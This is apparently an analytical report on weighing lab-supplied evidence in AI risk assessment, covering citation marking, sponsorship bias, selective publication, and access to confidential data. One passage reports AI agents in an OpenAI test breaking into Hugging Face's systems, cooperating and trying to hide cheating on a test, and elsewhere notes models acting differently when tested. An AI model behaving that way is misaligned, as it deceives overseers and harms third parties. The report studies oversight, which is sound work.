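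The disclosure was partly against Anthropic's interest, since safeguards are expensive and a dangerous model invites regulation. But the company also stood to gain. It announced the danger and its own remedy together, it benefits from a reputation for caution, and customers might want to buy a model that can help with hard biology. Outside evidence partly supports the result. Researchers who built a test of virology troubleshooting found that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts who took it. But a later randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) found that AI made no significant difference to novices on a core set of laboratory tasks. An assessor can trust that Anthropic got the result it reported, but should be much less sure that the result would lead to more weapons.

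In December 2025 the magazine WIRED, citing four unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. It also reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-written the ChatGPT usage study, left in September after concluding that it had become hard to publish good research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI responded that it had expanded its economic research.

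Cunningham's message is first-hand evidence that a researcher felt this pressure. It doesn't identify a finding that OpenAI suppressed, and the public can't tell whether the unpublished work was unwelcome, unfinished or weak. OpenAI could largely settle the question by listing the studies its economists began and what became of each. Until it does, an assessor could cite the episode as a reason to ask about unpublished work, but not as evidence that AI is doing more economic damage than OpenAI admits.

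Companies can also have good reasons not to publish results. Bengio and colleagues note that testers report biological and chemical evaluations in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because the details are sensitive. Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or to protect itself.

### The asterisk for industry sources

The AI Safety Report marks each "industry-affiliated" reference with an asterisk to warn readers about such interests. Bengio and colleagues use the term for papers published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of their authors at one. The table counts the asterisks in three stretches of the 2026 reference list. Sources are numbered in the order they are first cited, so each stretch roughly matches a part of the text.

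| Stretch of the reference list | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening pages, mostly on how AI works (1–115) | 115 | 49 | 43% |
| Cyberattacks (442–527) | 86 | 28 | 33% |
| Biological and chemical risks (528–601) | 74 | 13 | 18% |

The highest share is the least worrying because many of the opening references only document that a model exists, and the model's developer is the natural source for that.

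In the risk chapters, the share of references from industry understates how much the evidence depends on companies. A third of the cyber chapter's references come from industry. But in the table that Bengio and colleagues use to judge whether AI has contributed to the main types of cyber threat, 11 of the 14 sources have the asterisk that marks industry work. Most of those 11 come from firms that sell security products and so gain when customers worry about attacks. Bengio and colleagues handled the material carefully, judging, for example, that AI's contribution to data theft appeared limited.

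The chapter on biological and chemical risks has the same problem in a different form. It cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 at least eight times, including for the uplift study. None of these citations affects the 18%, because the card already had a reference number, 33, from the opening pages.

The asterisk is also missing from some papers that the definition appears to cover. The papers on PaLM-E, a robotics model from Google, and AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structures of biological molecules, don't have one. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback don't either. Counting those four would raise the share in the opening stretch to 46%. In the biology stretch, counting the original AlphaFold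 paper and one on AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations, would raise the share to 20%.

The unmarked papers all appeared in journals or conference proceedings, which the previous edition's narrower rule may explain. That edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), applied the asterisk only to company reports and to preprints with at least half of their authors at AI companies. The 2026 definition refers to "papers" in general, but the team probably broadened the wording without rechecking the older entries. A peer-reviewed paper by company staff may well deserve more trust than a preprint, but its authors still work for an AI company.

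Other entries show how hard it is to classify sources. McKinsey, a consultancy, and CrowdStrike, a security firm, get asterisks in 2026, though neither is an AI company in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative got one in 2025 despite being a non-profit. The Frontier Model Forum gets none, even though Bengio and colleagues describe it as an AI industry consortium. The 2025 edition at least warned readers that its classification was not exhaustive.

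The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives readers less help. In its Preliminary Report, none of references 88 to 194 has an industry mark. They include the blog post by Google's chief executive about AI-written code, a paper on Google's SynthID watermark, and an early Anthropic paper on making language models helpful and honest. Readers may recognise Google's name, but few will know that the last paper came from Anthropic. Reference 184, a trade magazine article about the high accuracy of an AI health assistant, is even harder to trace to a company. Only the web address shows that the product comes from Sber, the Russian group that employs one of the Panel's members. The Panel should adopt the asterisk for 2027, extend it to industry associations, and apply it wherever a company is the original source of a claim, whoever published it.

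### Why a label is not a weight

Even if every asterisk were correct, an assessor couldn't tell from them how far to discount each source. The AI Safety Report gives the same mark to Anthropic's uplift study, which discloses a danger, and to OpenAI's announcement of Aardvark, which advertises a security product.

Medicine has studied sponsorship for much longer. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), the main results were:

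- Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).
- They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).
- Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, by a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first result as moderate in quality and for the second as low. It had only four papers on side effects, too few to show a difference either way.

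By the usual checks, the company-funded studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The review concluded that standard tools for detecting bias miss something. Lisa Bero, the senior author, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

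*Negative pressure wound therapy*, an article on a treatment that applies suction to wounds, lists some well-known ways a sponsor can influence a result: choosing an unsuitable comparison, reporting only the more favourable analyses, and restricting publication or access to the data. One manufacturer had sponsored about two thirds of the randomized trials of the treatment, but the article had too little data to say definitely what effect this had. An AI lab could do something similar by comparing its new model with a weak rival, or by publishing only the best of several scores.

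A survey cited in *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests* found that none of 56 company-supported trials of anti-inflammatory drugs produced a result unfavourable to the company. That is unlikely to be due to luck, but it doesn't prove misconduct, because companies choose which drugs to test and presumably prefer those they expect to do well.

The same objection applies to the Cochrane ratios. Funding alone proves nothing about a particular study, and in some fields only companies fund the best studies. According to *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain*, industry has sponsored all the larger recent trials of implanted devices that treat pain with electrical stimulation. Many are well designed and follow patients for six months or more, and some authors have begun to question the idea of sponsorship bias. An assessor who excluded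 company-funded trials would be left mostly with small or old studies. For AI, the same rule would exclude nearly every test of a frontier model run without its safeguards.

But the objection can't explain everything Cochrane found. Choosing good products would produce favourable results, but it wouldn't make authors draw conclusions that their own results don't support. Another Cochrane review supports this. It compared reviews of medical research whose authors had financial conflicts of interest with reviews whose authors had none. The two studies that looked at results showed no evidence of a difference, but in seven studies that looked at conclusions, the conflicted authors were about twice as likely to favour the treatment (1.98, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.11). So readers of a system card would do well to start with the results and read the company's summary last.

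Assessors can't simply apply the medical ratios to AI. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, but a lab's interests depend on the claim. A lab gains if readers believe its model is capable and its safeguards hold, but it may gain or lose if they believe the model is dangerous.

### How selective publication changes the evidence

Choosing which studies to publish can influence a result, and this is especially hard to spot because every published study may be sound. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much it matters.

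Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a model gives novices dangerous help. If it does, a study still has a 0.2 chance of finding no such help (a null result), perhaps because the testers didn't push the model hard enough. If it doesn't, the chance of a null result is 0.8.

The lab announces one study in advance, carries it out and reports a null result. The assessor multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that result:

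- dangerous help: 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06
- no dangerous help: 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56

The new estimate is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.56), or about 0.10. The study has cut the estimate by two thirds.

Now suppose that the lab runs five independent studies without announcing them and publishes one null result if it gets any. If the model gives dangerous help, the chance of at least one null result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is almost 1. The new estimate is (0.30 × 0.67) ÷ (0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 1), or about 0.22. The published study could be identical to the one in the first case, but it should now change the assessor's estimate much less.

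The other four studies could reverse the conclusion. If all four had found dangerous help and the lab had published everything, the estimate would have risen to about 0.96.

In practice, an assessor rarely knows how many studies a lab ran. If one study and five studies seem equally likely, a null result lowers the estimate to about 0.17. Studies of one model also tend to be similar, because the same team often reuses questions. Five similar studies give a lab fewer chances of a lucky null result than five independent ones, so the effect would usually be smaller than in the example.

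The same reasoning explains why an admission against interest deserves more weight. If the lab runs a single study, finds dangerous help and says so, the estimate rises from 0.30 to about 0.63. It rises just as far if the lab usually withholds half of such findings, as long as it withholds true and false alarms equally often, because published warnings then become rarer but no less reliable. If a lab that prefers null results publishes a warning only because all five of its studies found danger, the estimate exceeds 0.99.

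This reasoning depends on knowing what the lab wants. A lab that profits from alarm could run five studies and publish one warning if any of them supports one. The table compares these cases.

| What the lab does | What readers see | Estimate of dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| Announces one study in advance | A null result | 0.10 |
| Runs five, shows a null result if it has one | A null result | 0.22 |
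| Announces one study in advance | A warning | 0.63 |
| Runs five, shows a warning if it has one | A warning | 0.39 |

When a lab announces a test before running it, the result is more informative, whether it is reassuring or alarming. This gives labs a reason to announce their tests, because a lab with a safe model gets more credit for a null result if readers know the lab didn't select it from several results.

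Without an announcement, the assessor has to judge each claim separately. A lab has little to gain from writing that its safeguards failed, so that admission should count for a good deal, but it has an obvious interest in writing that they worked. A statement that a new model can find software flaws is harder to judge, because a lab can use it both to warn governments and to attract customers. Anthropic's uplift study falls somewhere between a damaging admission and an advertisement, so it deserves more weight than a claim of safety but less than readers might give it based on the 0.63 in the table.

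A finding is more persuasive when two labs report it from separate evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite four sources, all marked with an asterisk, for their finding that groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. Companies that monitor different customers can partly confirm one another's reports, even though they share an interest in looking vigilant.

### Questions to ask of a lab's result

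Few results from labs will satisfy every question below. An assessor can still cite a result that doesn't, but should state its shortcomings in the same sentence.

1. **Did the lab fix the test beforehand?** The best evidence is a dated plan that names the tasks, the number of attempts or participants, and the result that would count as dangerous. A safety framework may set the danger threshold, but companies revise their frameworks, so the assessor needs the version that applied when testing began.

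2. **Has the lab reported every run?** This includes abandoned studies, other settings and earlier versions of the model. It also matters how hard the testers tried. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than tests before release had found, by surrounding them with additional software. One of their two sources is XBOW, a company that sells AI hacking tools and has its own reasons to report a large improvement. Still, if the testers made little effort, a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

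3. **Could an outsider repeat it?** That would take the same version of the model, the questions, the instructions and the scoring rules. For biological tests a company may be right to keep the questions secret. It can then let an independent tester see them in confidence, and still publish how many questions there were, who wrote them and how well human experts did.

4. **Is the tested model the one in use?** Anthropic ran its uplift study on models without the relevant safeguards, so the result describes what the models could do rather than what a customer would get. A test with the safeguards on has the opposite limit, because it can't show what would happen if someone removed them. Even a test of exactly the right model may mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so one that behaves well while its maker is testing it may behave differently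 with customers.

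## Using data that the labs do not publish

The complete record of a lab's test runs, or of an incident, usually exists only inside the company. An assessor who cites only public evidence may miss the best evidence, but if she reads the company's records in confidence, readers have to take her word for what they contain. Health authorities have tried both approaches when assessing a weedkiller and a flu drug.

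### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". According to IARC's *Q&A on Glyphosate*, its experts found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, sufficient evidence that it does so in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that it damages genetic material. IARC reviews only publicly available studies. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which also had unpublished studies from the manufacturers, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans.

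IARC and EFSA both reached conclusions about hazard, which is a substance's ability to cause cancer at some dose. Risk is the probability that it will do so at the doses people actually encounter. People often use this distinction to explain why the two agencies disagreed, but it only helps explain a third verdict. In 2016 a joint meeting of experts for the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk, which could be true even if IARC was right.

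According to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, EFSA's own explanation for the difference was mainly that IARC had examined commercial weedkillers, with their added ingredients, as well as glyphosate alone. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* describes a workshop whose participants looked at both explanations and concluded that neither was a main reason for the split. IARC had in any case based its animal finding on studies of pure glyphosate.

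The unpublished studies explain more of the disagreement. The Irish Examiner's *Variance in expert views on whether the herbicide glyphosate is carcinogenic* reported that EFSA called its larger body of evidence "one of the reasons for reaching different conclusions". According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona and colleagues, 2017), both agencies relied on industry experiments for the animal evidence, because only one published study had tested pure glyphosate for cancer in rats. EFSA read the original reports, but IARC used summaries that other official bodies had published in 1993 and 2004, so it missed five newer studies.

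Three of those five studies used mice, and in two of the three, kidney tumours reportedly became more common as the dose rose. EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounted such trends partly because no single dosed group differed significantly from the undosed animals. The workshop participants pointed out that the EPA's own guidelines accept either a significant trend or a significant difference in one group as enough to reject chance, and that an agency that demands both will miss more real effects. But researchers who check many types of tumour, in both sexes, across a dozen studies will find some rising trends by luck. EFSA's access therefore gave experts more results to disagree about without settling the matter, and a statistician outside the agency couldn't easily judge whose interpretation was better.

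For genetic damage, the choice of sources probably mattered more. US and EU regulators relied mostly on industry tests, about 1% of which were positive, according to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing the manufacturer Monsanto, counted positive results in about 70% of the peer-reviewed tests that IARC used. Neither percentage measures genetic damage alone, because published studies covered more products and methods than the industry's standard tests, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

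IARC's rule also had a drawback. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that often defends pesticides, recounts a 2017 Reuters report about Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's review. Blair knew of unpublished US government research that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer, and said it would have made the "probably carcinogenic" verdict less likely. The website accuses him of withholding the data, but IARC's rule would have excluded them whatever he did. IARC (2017) rejected what it called false claims in the media about its evaluation. A journal published the research in November 2017. It covered about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides and found no clear link.

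EFSA's approach exposed it to a different suspicion, that industry had influenced its review. According to *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, the German institute that reviewed the literature for EFSA supplied a text adapted from the manufacturers' own. EFSA also let industry representatives, but not campaign groups, see its final evaluation before publication. EFSA said that companies normally corrected only factual errors and typos in such cases. That may well be true, but it is hard to check when an agency keeps the underlying studies closed.

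In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release the cancer studies, because the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Under an EU law that has applied since March 2021, EFSA publishes the studies that companies submit, except for parts it accepts as confidential. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study. For AI, a duty to notify would be even more useful than a duty to publish, because it would make it harder for companies to publish selectively.

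In 2022 a US federal appeals court threw out the EPA's finding that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer, because the agency hadn't supported it adequately. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that people can't hold Monsanto liable under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label of Roundup, its glyphosate weedkiller (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*, 2026). The central issue was who decides what goes on a pesticide label, according to Johnson's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). An assessor who cited the 2026 ruling as evidence that glyphosate is safe, or the 2022 ruling as evidence that it isn't, would be misreading it.

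### Tamiflu

Reviewers at Cochrane, the medical network mentioned earlier, insisted on seeing the unpublished data on Tamiflu and on being free to discuss them.

Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug, in case of a pandemic. They relied on a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche-funded trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half. In 2006 Cochrane's reviewers accepted the article's claim about flu complications. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten trials. The reviewers asked Roche for the rest, and Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement, which they declined to sign.

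That December the team published an update without the unpublished trials and concluded that the evidence on complications was too weak to rely on. Roche promised full reports but at first supplied only parts. The European Medicines Agency released about 25,000 pages in 2011, and Roche handed over its complete set in 2013. The reviewers eventually had 107 clinical study reports from the agency, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of a similar drug. A clinical study report is a company's internal account of a trial, often thousands of pages long. It includes the trial plan, later changes to the plan and tables of side effects that a journal article has no room for.

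The review appeared in April 2014, more than four years after the first request. It covered 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Pneumonia seemed less common with the drug, but the full reports showed that many trials had never properly defined or confirmed cases. The benefit disappeared in trials that used detailed diagnostic forms. Nausea and vomiting were more common with the drug.

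Researchers still disagreed after they gained access to the data. In 2015 a group with Roche funding analysed individual patient records and found fewer hospital admissions among treated patients with confirmed flu. Cochrane's reviewers had counted everyone who entered the trials, partly because doctors usually have to prescribe before a test confirms the infection. But the two sides were now arguing over a choice of method that other researchers could examine, which was an improvement on 2009.

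An AI assessor can refuse to sign, as the reviewers did, and publish a weaker conclusion while she waits. But she can't wait four years as they did, because few people would still be using the model by then.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The UN Panel had only weeks to write its first thematic brief, on the summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. It released an advance unedited version on 21 September 2026.

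The web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists four kinds of source: OpenAI's disclosures, Hugging Face's disclosures, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. Only the first three deal directly with the incident, and they rely on two sets of records, because METR used data that OpenAI gave it. Everything the Panel reports about events inside OpenAI therefore comes originally from OpenAI's data. The table shows how far anyone else has confirmed the main statements.

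| Statement in the brief | Whose records | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got into Hugging Face's systems | Both companies' | The two accounts agree, and METR read agents' transcripts |
| Agents cooperated and tried to hide their cheating on a test | OpenAI's | METR read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later |
| No human directed the individual steps | OpenAI's | The transcripts fit this, for the same dates |
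| Related activity began in May | OpenAI's | Outside METR's dates |
| Agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's | Outside METR's remit |

The first statement in the table has very strong support. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two firms with different interests identified the same event from different logs. The statements at the bottom of the table have weaker support. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But OpenAI chose these advisers, and readers need to know which findings each one checked before giving their validation much weight.

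METR was unusually open about the terms it worked under. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, from 26 June to 13 July. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty excerpts. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and was not responsible for checking it.

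Even on these terms, METR was able to conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas the press had mostly described an attempt to steal its answers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. METR also admitted that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an assessor should read little into anything it left out.

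Others thought the access was too narrow. Readers commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that METR couldn't use the model behind about 95% of the activity and had to rely on AI to analyse the transcripts. METR itself says its AI helpers are often unreliable. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that METR's task was to answer a specific set of questions, not to look for root causes. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. His deadline for a reply was three days after the brief came out.

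Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made the best-known criticism of the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They objected to the choice of this incident, the way the Panel framed it, its emphasis on technical remedies over legal liability, and the opacity of the Panel itself. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They also think the Panel reads too much into the text that agents produce. The Panel explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group.

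Some of this criticism is unfair. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident, which is close to what the panel's critics say. The panel also discusses liability, but its mandate is to inform without prescribing, so it could hardly recommend new liability rules. The answer to Salvaggio, that governments need to know how the system behaved as well as who was responsible for it, applies here too. According to METR, agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

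But Tucker and colleagues are right that the brief covers the agents much more than the people who ran them, partly because of the terms of access. OpenAI let outsiders read thousands of pages of what its agents wrote, but it kept its own investigation and planned remedies outside METR's remit. Forlini notes that OpenAI also hasn't published the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The Panel could have included a paragraph on what nobody outside OpenAI had been able to examine, starting with who decided to run the tests this way and what they knew about earlier warnings.

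There is still a good case for publishing the brief. World leaders were meeting in New York that week, and waiting for a full investigation would have meant missing them, perhaps by years. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. Qinghua Lu, another member, stressed that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already have methods that AI could adapt. The Panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control and acknowledges that experts disagree about the worst outcomes.

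The Panel is less careful in its press release, where it writes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a large claim to draw from one incident at a company that had skipped basic precautions. The brief appeared four days before Ahmed reported on the Panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI. Those ties gave the Panel more reason to mark which sentences depend on OpenAI's own account.

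### Routes to lab-held data in late 2026

The resolution that created the UN Panel gives it no power to demand data, so it depends on what companies, governments and researchers share. The table compares the main ways the Panel can get data.

| Route | Who sees the data | What reaches an international panel |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Testers whom the lab invites | What the lab clears for publication |
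| Government institutes | The institute's staff | Published reports, often summaries |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Nothing guaranteed |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Public summaries, where companies issue them |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom regulators have vetted | The researchers' publications |

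Voluntary sharing has so far produced the most detail. For a 2026 report on the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no control over the rest of the text. METR can't simply pass its private reports to the UN. It sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), and a company would probably not invite METR back if its secrets appeared in a UN draft.

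Government institutes can test models before release, and their staff can handle information about weapons that no company should publish. In Britain and the United States, access still depends largely on agreements with the companies. An institute can't give the Panel a company's secrets, and a government may withhold a result for its own reasons, such as protecting national security or a firm based in its country.

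Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, the White House said on 3 December, according to Reuters. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who is paid by a company and reports to it may well improve the company's safety, but the Panel will learn nothing from the audit unless somebody publishes it. The Panel could ask now for a public statement from each auditor on what it examined and what it could not. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers a California bill, SB 813, that also addresses outside verification.

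Laws are better at making companies report than at making the reports public. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives signatories two to fifteen days to file a first incident report, depending on the harm. Officials then have to protect trade secrets. The Act also set up a scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The UN Panel has no such right, so the two panels could assess the same model at the same time with very different evidence, much as EFSA and IARC relied on different evidence.

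California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027, and the first might arrive in time for the Panel's May report. The totals would help show how often incidents happen, which is where outside evidence is poorest, but they can't confirm what happened in any particular incident.

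Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results freely available, which makes their work well suited to an assessment. But the Act covers AI only where it forms part of such a platform or search engine. A researcher can use it to study how a social network's recommendations affect teenagers, but not to obtain the safety tests of a model that businesses rent.

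None of these routes would have given the Panel the records it most lacked in September. Common Dreams quotes two experts who pointed out that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and that outsiders had examined it only with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for such investigations. Until such a body exists, the Panel can ask the holders of closed data for answers instead of documents. An institute that is not allowed to release its results might still be able to confirm, in a letter the Panel can publish, that it tested four models for a certain ability and found it in three.

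### Rules for confidential evidence

An AI assessment should accept confidential evidence, because a rule like IARC's would exclude most of what anyone knows about frontier models. But the wording of each finding then has to make clear who saw the evidence. The table gives three grades, with example wording for each. The example for the top grade is invented.

| Who has seen the evidence | Conditions | Wording it permits |
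|---|---|---|
| Several authors | At least three inspect it, none with ties to the company or a competitor, and they publish a note on what they saw | "Three members of the Panel read the records of all 400 test runs and found two in which the safeguards failed." |
| A trusted third party | The body is named, and its terms on payment, scope and redaction are public | "METR, which read transcripts that OpenAI supplied, concluded that agents tried to hide their cheating." |
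| Only the company | The company has made the statement publicly | "OpenAI states that related activity began in May 2026. METR did not examine that period." |

Having several authors inspect the data guards against one person misreading it, and against the goodwill that a few days as a company's guest can create. The note matters as much as the visit, because without it the assessment would rest on a Panel member's memory, which is little better than the personal communications that the IPCC bars. If the visitors write down what they asked for, what they received and what the company refused, the assessment can cite the note, as IPBES cites its workshop reports. A visitor who disagrees with the others should be able to say so in it. Security rules may stop members of some nationalities from seeing some data, so the Panel should publish the reason whenever a government or company turns a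 member away.

Trust in a third party should depend on the
particular piece of work rather than the organization's name. METR's August report meets the conditions in the table because it states who paid for what, which dates OpenAI chose and what OpenAI could remove. An audit that the company paid for could also meet them if the auditor published its terms, but the assessment should mention the payment when it cites the audit.

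When a company asserts something without evidence, both the chapter and the summary should attribute the claim to the company. An author should never rewrite "the company reports no serious incidents" as "there were no serious incidents". A main finding should not rest on a company's reassurance about its own product, but it can rest on a warning that goes against the company's interest, if the sentence names the company.

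Companies will ask for changes before publication. They can reasonably ask an author to remove a trade secret or a detail that would help an attacker, but not a conclusion. An author who agrees to a cut should tell readers roughly what it concerned. In a review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) removed a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison would have helped readers judge how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice, but METR kept its conclusions and described the cut in a footnote. At the front of its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR went further and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The Panel could require a similar statement from every third party it relies on.

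Requests also need a deadline, or a company can promise data for years, as Roche did. The Panel could send its requests for the May 2027 report in January and close the list when it finishes the second draft. It should then publish the requests with the replies. If by the deadline OpenAI has not supplied the instructions it gave its agents, the Panel can say so, and governments can decide whether to ask for them.

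## Weighing harms reported from the places where AI is used

A lab's records contain little about what happens when a hospital or a welfare office uses AI. That evidence has to come from the places where AI is used, and some produce far more of it than others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges in its Preliminary Report that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. Both labour studies it compares, for example, are from rich countries. The panel warns that policy based on such evidence may not suit the countries where two thirds of the world's workers live. For the same reason, the number of harms reported in a country depends partly on how many researchers and reporters are looking for them there.

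### The map of climate studies

Climate assessors have the same problem, and one team has measured it. Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, worked in four steps:

1. **Find the studies.** The team labelled more than 2,000 papers by hand and used them to train BERT, a language model, to recognise research on climate impacts in two large databases of journals. It found about 102,000 papers, with an uncertainty range of 65,000 to 164,000.
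2. **Place them on a map.** The model picked out where each study took place, what kind of impact it described, and whether temperature or rainfall was responsible. The team then assigned the studies to the cells of a grid covering the world.
3. **Check the climate separately.** For each cell, the team compared temperature and rainfall records since about 1950 with natural variability and with climate models. It attributed a trend to human influence if the trend was too large to be natural and matched the models.
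4. **Lay one map over the other.** This shows where the climate has changed and how many studies describe the consequences.

The third step is the important one, because a temperature record doesn't depend on whether anyone has studied the local crops or hospitals. If a cell has warmed and has no studies, the likeliest explanation is that researchers haven't gone there. In *What 100,000 studies tell us about climate impacts around the world* (2021), Callaghan and Schleussner give these figures for impacts driven by temperature:

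| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People living where human influence has changed temperatures | 90% | 72% |
| Share of those people whose area has many studies of the effects | Almost 90% | 22% |

Multiplying the rows gives about 80% of people in high-income countries and 16% in low-income ones. The abstract of the journal article gives a smaller ratio, two to one, for impacts in general. Callaghan and Schleussner stress that sparse evidence doesn't mean people in poor countries are unaffected by climate change.

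For the climate itself, the method also separates "no effect found" from "not studied". In an online guide to the map, Callaghan (2021) gives three reasons why the team may have been unable to attribute a rainfall trend in a place to people: the data are missing, the trend is within natural variability, or the models predicted the opposite trend. A government would want to know which reason applied to its territory.

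The map is less useful for understanding the impacts. It sorts papers by place, cause and type, so a study that looked for crop damage and found none has no category of its own. The team didn't filter papers by quality, and the model put some research on river salmon under the wrong ecosystem. De Rijke and colleagues add that AI search tools work well where there is a lot of data, so the tools can worsen gaps in coverage. The limited evidence on how well such tools work comes mostly from English-language publications.

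An AI assessment could make a similar map if it had a substitute for the temperature record. The obvious candidate is a measure of where people use AI, based on government contracts, surveys and the labs' usage figures by country. A country with millions of users and no studies would then appear as a gap in research instead of a place without problems. The labs' figures alone wouldn't be enough, because many systems that decide who gets a loan or a pension don't come from a frontier lab.

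### What each kind of source can prove

Until such a map exists, assessors have to work with the reports that reach them. The table lists the main kinds.

| Source | Good evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
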